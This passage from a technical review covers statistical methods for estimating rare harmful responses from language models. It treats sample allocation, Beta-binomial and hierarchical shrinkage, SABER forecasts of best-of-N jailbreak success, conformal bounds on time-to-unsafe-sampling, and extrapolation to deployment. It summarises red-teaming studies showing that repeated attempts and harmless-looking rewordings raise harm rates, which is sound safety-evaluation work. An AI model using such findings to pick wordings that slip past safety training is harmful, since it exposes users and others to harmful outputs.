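| Prompts × samples per prompt | Error for the benchmark itself | Error for the wider population |
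|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | not possible | 0.10 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.095 | 0.13 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Testing only some of a benchmark's prompts makes the score less precise, even when the tester cares only about that benchmark, because the tester has to infer the results for the prompts left out. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when m of the M prompts are chosen at random, the between-prompt term of the variance becomes (1 − m/M) · B/m, which is zero when every prompt is used.

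Treating all 10,000 responses as independent draws is a mistake, because it gives a standard error of 0.10 points for every row of the table. For 100 prompts with 100 samples each, the real standard error for the wider population is three times larger.

For estimating a population average, more prompts are always at least as good as more samples per prompt if new prompts take no extra effort to obtain. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes that one response per prompt is best whenever prompts differ at all, though for a different quantity whose variance has the same form. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan used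 all 200 available questions before rewording any of them.

People have to write and check harmful prompts, which takes effort. Sampling only one response per prompt also gives almost no information about the other three summaries.

### Giving some prompts more samples than others

For a fixed benchmark, the tester can also reduce the error by sampling some prompts more than others. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey design, gives each prompt samples in proportion to its standard deviation, √(p_i(1 − p_i)). In the 1,000-prompt example, all the samples would go to the 100 prompts with a 10% chance of a harmful response, and the standard error would fall from 0.095 to 0.03 percentage points.

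The tester doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating them from a small first round and then allocating the rest of the budget. This can badly underestimate the average when harm is rare. With five first-round samples per prompt, 59% of the prompts with a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response would draw none. Their estimated standard deviation would be zero, so they would get no further samples and count as completely safe. The estimated average would be around 0.4% instead of 1%. A tester can avoid this bias by giving every prompt some samples in the second round and computing the average from that round alone.

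Kher and colleagues allocate samples to estimate the number of prompts above a threshold. They start with a separate Beta prior for each prompt and update it after every response. They then sample the prompt where another response should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. A prompt close to the threshold usually gets many samples, while one far from it soon gets no more. This method took over 50% fewer responses than sampling all prompts equally on MT-Bench, and 43% to 44% fewer on two tests of AI agents.

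On JailbreakBench, the method saved almost no samples when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. Most prompts were above that rate, but not far enough above it for a few refusals to show it. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the samples. A strict limit on harm would create the same difficulty. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless responses, so if nearly every prompt on a list is safe, nearly every prompt needs that many, and choosing the order carefully saves little.

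### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula B/m assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

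Safety benchmarks have the same problem, because their creators often write many variations on one known weakness. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts from four sets of attacks by similarity of meaning. They found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

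If two models tend to do badly on the same prompts, testing both on one set of prompts removes some of the between-prompt error, so the difference between their average scores has a smaller standard error than it would with separate sets. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the prompt-by-prompt differences. Sampling each prompt repeatedly also reduces the standard error. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

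### When the whole list is clean

If no prompt on the list draws a harmful response, the tester can pool the samples to get a low upper bound on the average. The probability of this result is

(1 − p₁)^n · (1 − p₂)^n · … · (1 − p_m)^n

For a given average p̄, the product is largest when all the harm probabilities are equal, so it is never more than (1 − p̄)^(mn). Setting that expression equal to 0.05 gives

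p̄ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/(mn)) ≈ 3/(mn)

The bound is valid even if the prompts differ greatly, because differences only make a clean result less likely.

Pooling still works for upper limits when a few responses are harmful. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) derives the best possible one-sided limits for an average of unequal probabilities. When harm is rare, its 95% upper limit equals the pooled Clopper-Pearson limit. When exactly one response is harmful, the correct lower limit is 0.05/(mn), slightly below the Clopper-Pearson value of 0.0513/(mn). *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) had already shown that one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals are not fully reliable for unequal probabilities, but the error is negligible when harm is rare.

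Suppose 100 prompts each draw 1,000 harmless responses. The average harm probability is then below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. A single prompt could still have a harm probability of 0.3%, because the average would be 0.003% if the other 99 were at zero.

That 0.3% limit, or 3/n, holds for all 100 prompts at once without a Bonferroni correction. If any prompt had a higher harm probability, the chance that all 1,000 responses to it were harmless would be below 5%, and the chance that every prompt drew only harmless responses could be no higher. The correction is needed when some prompts have drawn harmful responses and the tester wants a joint bound for the rest.

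These bounds apply only to the 100 prompts tested. If those prompts are a random sample from a wider population, up to about 3% of the prompts in that population could always draw a harmful response, since a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The upper bound on the population average is therefore about 3/m, or 3% with m = 100 prompts. That is 1,000 times the bound for the benchmark, and taking more samples per prompt can't lower it.

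### Why the worst prompt looks worse than it is

Suppose that 100 prompts each have a 1% probability of drawing a harmful response, and that a tester samples 100 responses to each. The highest observed share of harmful responses will be about 4.2% on average, because it comes from whichever prompt happened to draw the most. This overestimate is smaller when one prompt is much worse than the others, or when the tester samples more responses per prompt.

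Drawing new samples for the prompt with the highest estimate gives an unbiased estimate of its harm probability, provided the tester leaves out the old samples. Angell and colleagues did this for the rewordings with the highest estimates. The new estimate applies only to the chosen prompt, and another prompt on the list may have a higher harm probability.

Bayesian estimates can have the same bias. Kher and colleagues estimate the worst prompt by drawing a random value from each prompt's posterior distribution, keeping the most extreme one, and repeating this 10,000 times. If a model gave 50 responses to each of 100 prompts and all were harmless, this method with a uniform prior would give a median of about 9% for the worst harm probability. Each prompt's posterior gives some probability to high values, so the largest of 100 draws is usually well above zero.

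### Shrinking noisy estimates towards the rest of the list

A hierarchical model reduces this bias by using the results for all the prompts to estimate each one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a Beta-binomial model. It assumes that the harm probabilities on the list follow a Beta(a, b) distribution and that the number of harmful responses to each prompt, k_i, is binomial. Instead of choosing a and b in advance, they fit them to the data by maximising

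Σ [log β(k_i + a, n − k_i + b) − log β(a, b)]

where β is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's probabilities add up to one. The posterior for prompt i is then Beta(a + k_i, b + n − k_i), and its mean is

(a + k_i)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the observed share, k_i/n, and the mean of the fitted distribution, a/(a + b). The observed share has a weight of n/(n + a + b), which grows with n. For a Beta distribution, a + b equals W/B. If the prompts differ little, B is small and the estimates move strongly towards the mean. In the example where all 100 prompts are at 1%, the fit would usually move the highest estimate most of the way from 4.2% back towards 1%.

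Fitting a and b takes fewer samples per prompt than measuring each p_i. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 159 prompts, 50 samples per prompt gave almost the same precision as 1,000. But they drew the true probabilities from a Beta distribution, and the probabilities in a real benchmark may not follow one.

The table shows the estimates for a fitted distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 39.6, which has a mean of 1%.

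| Harmful responses | Observed share | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 14.6% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 19.3% |

If the fitted distribution is right, the 4.8% is a better estimate than the 20%, because prompts that draw two harmful responses in ten would have a harm probability of 4.8% on average, and most of those counts would be high by chance. If a prompt's harm probability really is 20%, however, the shrunken estimate is only about a quarter of the true value. Under this distribution, fewer than one prompt in 50,000 has a harm probability above 20%, but a benchmark could easily contain an exception, such as a kind of request that the developer forgot to cover in safety training. A tester should therefore draw more samples for any prompt with a surprisingly high count before accepting the lower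 estimate, and publish the raw counts alongside it.

Grouping the prompts can limit the damage. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data with several levels, such as repeated responses to a prompt, prompts within a category, and categories within a benchmark. A simple model of this kind is

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + category effect + prompt effect

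The effects at each level follow a distribution whose spread the program estimates from the data. The estimate for a fraud prompt with few samples then moves mainly towards those for the other fraud prompts, and the estimate for the fraud category moves towards that for the whole benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The result also depends most on the model's assumptions in these evaluations, because there is little data to test them against. Keller and colleagues use a related type of model, which gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. NIST notes that the extra precision requires more assumptions, though the models also offer some ways to check them.

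Llewellyn and colleagues go further and give all the prompts in a group the same probability of success. In tests on two small models, this reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. The assumption is risky for harm, because a model can behave differently on similarly worded prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated Qwen2.5 7B's harm probability at one in 5,000 for a StrongREJECT prompt about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and at 45% for a rewording with the same meaning. A shared estimate of about 22% would be half the estimate for the rewording and over 1,000 times the estimate for the original.

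## Predicting failures over many attempts from few samples

A tester who draws 100 responses to each prompt often wants to predict how likely a harmful response is over 1,000 or 10,000 attempts, because a persistent attacker can make that many. Some prompts draw harmful responses so rarely that 100 samples will probably contain none, so the forecast depends on what the tester assumes about those prompts' harm probabilities.

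### The wait for the first harmful response

If a tester knows a prompt's harm probability p, the chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts is simply 1 − (1 − p)^N. The number of attempts it takes to get the first harmful response, T, follows the geometric distribution:

P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) · p

The formula multiplies the chance that the first t − 1 responses are harmless by the chance that the next one is harmful. The average wait for a harmful response is 1/p attempts, but individual waits vary a lot. If p is one in 1,000, half of all waits end within 693 attempts, about one in 20 ends within 51, and one in 20 lasts longer than 2,995. Past attempts don't affect the remaining wait, which still averages 1,000 attempts after 1,000 harmless responses.

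### Estimating the rate without extrapolating

Suppose the tester doesn't know p but has seen k harmful responses among n. For any N up to n, the tester can imagine picking N of these responses at random. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − C(n − k, N)/C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N responses from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses this formula to estimate how often a model solves a programming problem within several tries, a measure called pass@k. The estimate is unbiased because any N of the responses are themselves N independent draws from the model. Averaging it over the prompts of a benchmark gives an unbiased estimate of the at-least-once rate.

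The more obvious method is to substitute the observed share of harmful responses, k/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. A prompt with p = 1% has a 63% chance of drawing a harmful response in 100 attempts, but plug-in estimates from 100 samples average only 47%. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

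The unbiased formula doesn't work when N is larger than n, because it is impossible to choose 1,000 responses from 100. The plug-in estimate still works, but it is often very inaccurate. A prompt with p = 0.2% draws no harmful response in 100 attempts 82% of the time, and the plug-in forecast for 1,000 attempts is then zero, while the true chance is 86%. In the other 18% of cases, the observed share is at least 1% and the forecast is almost 100%. For a benchmark consisting of such prompts, the forecast would average 18%. The average forecast can never exceed the share of prompts that have already drawn a harmful response.

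Putting the average harm probability of the whole benchmark into the formula causes the opposite error, overestimating the rate when the attacker repeats the same prompts, because many of the harmful responses come from prompts that have already drawn one. The calculation would be right if every attempt used a new, randomly chosen prompt.

### SABER

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), fills the gap by assuming that harm probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across prompts. It fits a and b (α and β in the paper) to the counts of harmful responses, using the Beta-binomial likelihood described in the previous section. Feng and colleagues provide it as a Python package.

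Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives the expected share of prompts that are still clean after N attempts:

share still clean = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N)/(Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is much larger than b, this is approximately

share still clean ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

If harm probabilities across prompts follow a Beta distribution with first parameter a, the share of prompts with a probability below a small value x is proportional to x^a. The prompts that have drawn no harmful response after N attempts are mostly those with a harm probability below about 1/N. Their share therefore follows a power law in N, and every tenfold increase in the number of attempts divides it by 10^a.

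For a = 0.4 and b = 4, the exact formula gives:

| Attempts per prompt | At-least-once rate | Share still clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% |
| 100 | 74% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 4% |

If the tester put the 9% average into 1 − (1 − p)^N instead, the forecast for 100 attempts would be over 99.9%.

Feng and colleagues got their best results from a version called the anchored estimator. It starts from the share of prompts that are still clean after n attempts and uses the fit only to extend the curve:

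forecast = 1 − (share still clean after n) · (n/N)^a

If 26.4% of prompts have drawn no harmful response after 100 attempts and a = 0.4, the forecast share of prompts that draw at least one within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 · 0.398, or 89%. This version doesn't use b directly, and starting from an observed rate corrects some of the error if the distribution isn't exactly a Beta.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given rate. In this example, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts. This estimate is sensitive to a. It would be about 11,600 with a = 0.35 and about 4,000 with a = 0.45. Feng and colleagues report three such predictions from 200 attempts per prompt. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

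### How well the forecasts did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using three automated attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. The attacks reword the request, so each request's probability is an average over rewordings as well as responses, but the formulas are the same.

For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true rates. They then forecast the rate for 1,000 attempts using only 100 of these attempts per request, picked at random. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored estimator and 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 1.25, which doesn't match its table of results.) In the worst case, the true rate was 88.6%, SABER's forecast was 82.5%, and the plug-in forecast was 67.0%.

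Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

The test covers only failures that are fairly common. The average harm probability under the fitted distributions ranged from 3% to 68%, and in five of the 12 combinations the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which leaves little room for error. Unaltered requests usually draw harmful responses much less often, and the anchored formula can then be far off. For example, if a = 0.4 and b = 400, the average harm probability is 0.1%, and the at-least-once rate after 100 attempts is 8.5%, similar to the 11% that Angell and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 attempts the true rate is 39%, but the anchored formula gives 64%, because 100 attempts are too few for the power law to hold when b is 400. Feng and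 colleagues correct for this by replacing n and N in the formula with n + b + (a − 1)/2 and N + b + (a − 1)/2, which gives the correct 39% here.

The plug-in estimate is also a weak baseline, since it ignores every prompt that has not yet drawn a harmful response. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared a Beta-binomial fit with stronger baselines. The most common method estimates the at-least-once rate for each N up to n, plots it on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues note that the plotted points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not be straight yet.

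For example, suppose that the share of prompts still clean after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. This simplified formula gives 100% at N = 1 and 17% at N = 10. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes forecasts 0.5% at N = 1,000. The true value is 5%, because the second term starts small but falls much more slowly than the first.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, and compared the predictions with results from 10,000 real attempts at each item. The straight-line method often predicted rates above 100%. The Beta-binomial fit came closest to the real results across the models and datasets.

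Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the samples were spread over the prompts. Their program sends the next attempt to the prompt with the fewest harmful responses so far, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts, so it soon stops sampling prompts that fail easily. In simulations this did much better than sampling all prompts equally when a few were far harder than the rest, but they couldn't isolate its benefit on the real data.

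### The forecast depends on the probabilities that are hardest to measure

With unlimited samples, the method of Kazdan and colleagues converges to the Beta distribution that best fits the benchmark. They note that its forecast can still be wrong, because the real harm probabilities may not follow a Beta distribution.

The problem is worst for prompts whose harm probability is near zero. Suppose that 80 of 100 prompts fail easily and the other 20 each have a harm probability of one in 2,000. If the tester samples each prompt 100 times, there is a 37% chance that none of those 20 fails. The results would look the same if those 20 prompts could never fail. But after 10,000 attempts per prompt, the share of prompts that fail at least once would be almost 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. A forecast from a Beta fit extends the pattern of the prompts that did fail, which may not apply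 to the other 20.

A Beta distribution also gives no probability to p being exactly zero, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. But some prompts can never draw a harmful response, for example because a cut-off removes every token that could begin one. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of such prompts to the model, which makes the rate level off at 1 − π. Estimating π requires distinguishing a probability of zero from a very small one, which isn't possible from a sample with no harmful responses. The judge's false alarms can also make a prompt that never draws a harmful response appear to draw one.

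Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption by testing whether the observed counts were plausible under the fitted distribution. Nine of the 12 combinations passed at the 5% level. This is weak support, because three or more would fail only about 2% of the time if the assumption were correct and the tests were independent. The forecasts for the three that failed had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the rest, so the violations made the forecasts less accurate but not useless. Passing the test is also little evidence that the distribution is right for probabilities too small to affect the counts.

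*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the assumption over a longer range, with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen2.5 models. Each attempt added different random noise to the model's input. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent of the power law rises while N is small compared with b and then stays constant. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

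A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, fitted better than a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted both to data from up to 100 noisy versions of each request and forecast the share of prompts that would stay clean over up to 10,000 versions. The log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, and the Beta forecasts by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely small probabilities, so fewer prompts stay clean for very long. If real harm probabilities are closer to log-normal, that could explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low.

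Biroli's log-normal fit, however, used 300 responses to each of the 100 noisy versions of a request, or 30,000 responses per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the shape of the distribution than about forecasting from few samples. The main judge also flagged many harmless responses. In a human check of one model's responses, only 14% of those it flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The log-normal forecasts were still the more accurate ones with the stricter judge's labels.

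### Power laws and exponential decay

If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p, the chance that N attempts all stay clean is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because the prompts that fail easily do so early, leaving those that rarely fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the share of clean prompts falls as a power law, N^(−a), if and only if the density of p across prompts is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero. A Beta distribution has this shape, but a log-normal distribution does not.

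Their theorem explains an exception in earlier attack experiments on 159 HarmBench requests. The data for several leading models looked like a power law, but the at-least-once rate of Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had drawn a harmful response from Llama 3 8B within the number of attempts made, so there were no extremely resistant prompts to slow the rise.

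Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, give a formula that covers both patterns. Let p_min be the lowest harm probability in the population of prompts. For large N,

share still clean ≈ C · N^(−ν) · (1 − p_min)^N

where C and ν are constants. If some prompts have harm probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, p_min is zero, the last factor is 1 and the power law holds. If even the safest prompt has some minimum probability of failing, the last factor eventually dominates and the share falls exponentially.

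Halder and colleagues found the power law when they sent harmful requests without an attack. Under a strong attack, Llama 3.2 3B showed exponential decay instead. They attribute this to the attack raising the harm probability of even the safest prompts. A stronger GPT model still followed an approximate power law under attack.

The exponential factor is easy to miss in a small sample. If p_min is 0.2%, the factor is 0.82 at 100 attempts, 0.14 at 1,000 and about two in a billion at 10,000. A tester with 100 samples per prompt would see only a slight bend in the curve, and a power-law forecast for 10,000 attempts would greatly overestimate how many prompts had drawn no harmful response.

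Biroli offers another explanation for the exponential decay. Every benchmark has a finite number of prompts, so one prompt has the lowest harm probability. Once N is large enough, that prompt accounts for nearly all of the remaining share, which then falls exponentially even if the wider population of prompts follows a different law. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decay began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

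The rate rises faster than the power law predicts under either explanation, so a forecast about the benchmark itself does not depend on which one is right. The explanations matter for claims about prompts outside the benchmark, some of which may be harder than any in it.

These experiments support forecasts to about ten times the number of samples per prompt, at least for common failures. Forecasts to a hundred times that number depend much more on the assumed distribution, and a tester can show this by reporting results for both a Beta and a log-normal fit. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need to forecast several orders of magnitude further than their own reference data reach.

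### A lower bound on the wait for a new prompt

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) forecast the waiting time T, which they call the time-to-unsafe-sampling. Their method takes the text of a new prompt and, without sampling any responses to it, returns a number L chosen so that the first unsafe response comes no earlier than attempt L for at least 90% of prompts.

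The tester first samples many responses to a set of training prompts, then trains a small language model to predict p, the probability that a response is unsafe, from a prompt's text. The tester then uses the geometric distribution to convert the predicted p into a lower bound on when the first unsafe response will come. If the predicted p is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it comes at attempt 106 or later.

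The predictor may be wrong, so the tester has to check it on a separate set of calibration prompts. Sampling each of these prompts until it fails would take far too long. If the tester stops after C harmless responses, they know only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival times in a medical trial are censored in the same way for patients who are still alive when it ends. Leaving out the censored prompts would make T look too small, because the prompts with the largest T are the most likely to be censored.

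Davidov and colleagues get around this by sampling only as far as a predicted bound requires. To check whether a prompt lasts 106 attempts, the tester needs to know only whether one of the first 105 responses is unsafe. The procedure, simplified slightly, is:

1. For each calibration prompt i, compute the number of responses f_i needed to check its longest plausible bound.
2. Select the prompt for testing with probability π_i. If it is selected, sample up to f_i responses and stop early if one is unsafe. Otherwise, sample none.
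3. Estimate the share of prompts that fail before their bounds. Each tested prompt that does so counts as 1/π_i prompts, to represent similar ones that weren't selected.
4. Raise or lower all the bounds together by changing the confidence level used to compute them. Keep the highest setting for which the estimated share stays at or below 10%.

Step 4 is a form of conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to correct a predictor's output without assuming the predictor is accurate.

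Prompts with a low selection probability π_i have large weights, which make the estimate in step 3 noisy. Davidov and colleagues therefore minimise the average of 1/π_i while keeping the expected number of responses, Σ f_i · π_i, within the budget. The solution makes π_i proportional to 1/√f_i, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that 100 prompts need 10 responses each, another 100 need 1,000 each, and the budget is 11,000 responses. The best plan tests all the prompts in the first group and about a tenth of those in the second.

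The method was tested on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences designed to measure toxicity. The first half of each sentence served as the prompt, and the small model Llama 3.2 1B completed it. A classifier called Detoxify labelled the completions. The experiment used about 30 million responses, including about 25 million to train the predictor (500 per training prompt).

Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. With the optimised allocation, close to 90% of test prompts took at least as many attempts to draw a harmful response as their bounds specified. This held at every budget tested, from 10 to 1,200 responses per calibration prompt.

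Larger budgets also gave higher bounds, partly because the experiment capped each bound at twice the average budget per prompt. With an average of 10 responses per calibration prompt, no bound could exceed 20. SABER extrapolates beyond the number of attempts made, whereas this method can report a bound of 20 attempts only if it samples at least some prompts up to 20 times.

In return, its guarantee doesn't depend on a Beta distribution or an accurate predictor. It also doesn't require the responses to a prompt to be independent, so it could apply to an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last reply. The calibration and future prompts must be random draws from the same population, and the tester must set the sampling limits before seeing any responses. The guarantee allows for error in the calibration, and at the experiment's settings it gives 95% confidence that at least about 86% of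 prompts will last as long as their bounds, slightly below the 90% target.

The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for any particular one. If a tenth of the prompts fail on the first attempt, the method could give all of those prompts a bound of 1,000 attempts and still meet the 90% target, provided that the bounds for the others were correct. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within a group of prompts chosen for their high or low bounds. A developer therefore can't exempt the prompts with the highest bounds from further checks on the assumption that 90% of them will last as long as their bounds indicate.

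## From benchmark prompts to claims about deployment

A benchmark score describes how a model responds to a chosen list of prompts. To estimate how many harmful responses the public will receive, a developer also needs to know how often users send each kind of prompt and how many prompts they send in total.

### From a rate to a number of harmful responses

Let D(x) be the share of all requests that consist of prompt x, and p(x) that prompt's harm probability. For n requests,

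expected harmful responses = n · Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over every prompt x

The sum is the chance that a randomly chosen request draws a harmful response. In the first section's example, it is one in a million and users send a million requests a day, so the average is one harmful response a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The chance of no harmful responses is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one by multiplying the number of requests by the probability of a harmful response to each, which gives 100% here. This approximation is accurate only when the product is much smaller than one.

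The 63% also assumes that harmful responses occur independently. Suppose a jailbreak spreads online on one day in 100 and produces 100 harmful responses that day, with none on the other 99 days. The average is still one a day, but a given day has only a 1% chance of at least one harmful response.

Most benchmarks leave out D(x). The table shows why D(x) matters, using invented figures for a service that receives 10 million requests a day.

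| Kind of request | Requests a day | Average harm probability | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 9,989,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Sensitive but legitimate | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

A benchmark of harmful requests would give an average probability of 1%. Multiplying that by 10 million daily prompts gives 100,000 harmful responses a day, when the expected number is 12. If users sent the same model ten times as many harmful requests, the expected number would rise to about 102.

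### When only the prompt is random

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of this sum in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt either always or never produces the target output, and the sum is the share of prompts that produce it.

Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the output was a single token. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

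One group of methods was importance sampling, applied to prompts instead of responses. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any prompt that triggers the output token. Its main version splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 samples give about four billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce that token. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate.

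Importance sampling over prompts requires the probability of each prompt, D(x). This is known exactly for an artificial distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real users' prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates under that model, but leave this to future work.

### One request in many wordings

A benchmark usually contains one wording of each request, while users phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues showed how much the wording matters by testing 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT prompts, even though none of the rewordings was designed to get around the model's safety training.

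| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in 10^12 | 0.15% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The very low estimates for the original wordings may be far too low, for the reasons given in earlier sections, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. But these errors can't explain most of the difference, because in 200 plain samples for each of the highest-scoring rewordings, the share of harmful responses was in line with the estimate.

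Some of the difference may come from changes in meaning. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of their printed examples are milder. In one original, the user asks for help with a credit card dispute and admits that the aim is to trick the shop. In the rewording, the user no longer mentions a "trick" and asks for help to "proceed legally".

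For deployment, the average probability of harm across wordings of a request matters more than the probability for any one wording, and a single bad wording can dominate that average. If one wording in 25 has a harm probability of 19% and the other 24 are all near one in a million, the average is about 0.8%. A benchmark that tested only one of the other 24 would underestimate that average by a factor of about 8,000.

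### Forecasting the worst unseen prompt

Angell and colleagues then asked how bad the worst of n new prompts is likely to be. Let F(t) be the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most t. If the new prompts are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, the chance of encountering at least one such prompt is about 10% among 100 new prompts and 63% among 1,000.

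To test this, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% (about 2,300) to estimate F and the other 70% (about 5,400) to represent deployment. The forecasts closely matched the results for the second group at a range of thresholds.

A random split is an easy test because it puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request land in the deployment group is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. So every request in the deployment group almost certainly also appeared in the evaluation group, in seven or eight other wordings on average. Real users will also send requests that no one has listed. Holding out whole requests, or whole categories such as fraud, would be a harder test.

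The same proposal model produced the estimates for both groups. If it missed a kind of harmful response, the forecast and the result would both be too low and would still agree.

The method also can't predict that a new prompt will exceed the highest estimate in the evaluation group. If none of the 2,300 prompts has an estimate above t, then F(t) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. This hardly matters when the deployment group is just over twice as large, but it can matter for a public service, which may receive millions of times as many prompts as its developer tested.

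### Extrapolating the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast beyond the worst prompt tested. They start with the harm probability of each evaluation prompt, which they call its elicitation probability, and extrapolate to the harm probability that only one prompt in n reaches. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, a tester can observe the level that one in 100 reaches and, roughly, the level for one in 1,000, but needs a formula to estimate the level for one in 100,000.

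They first convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under it, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

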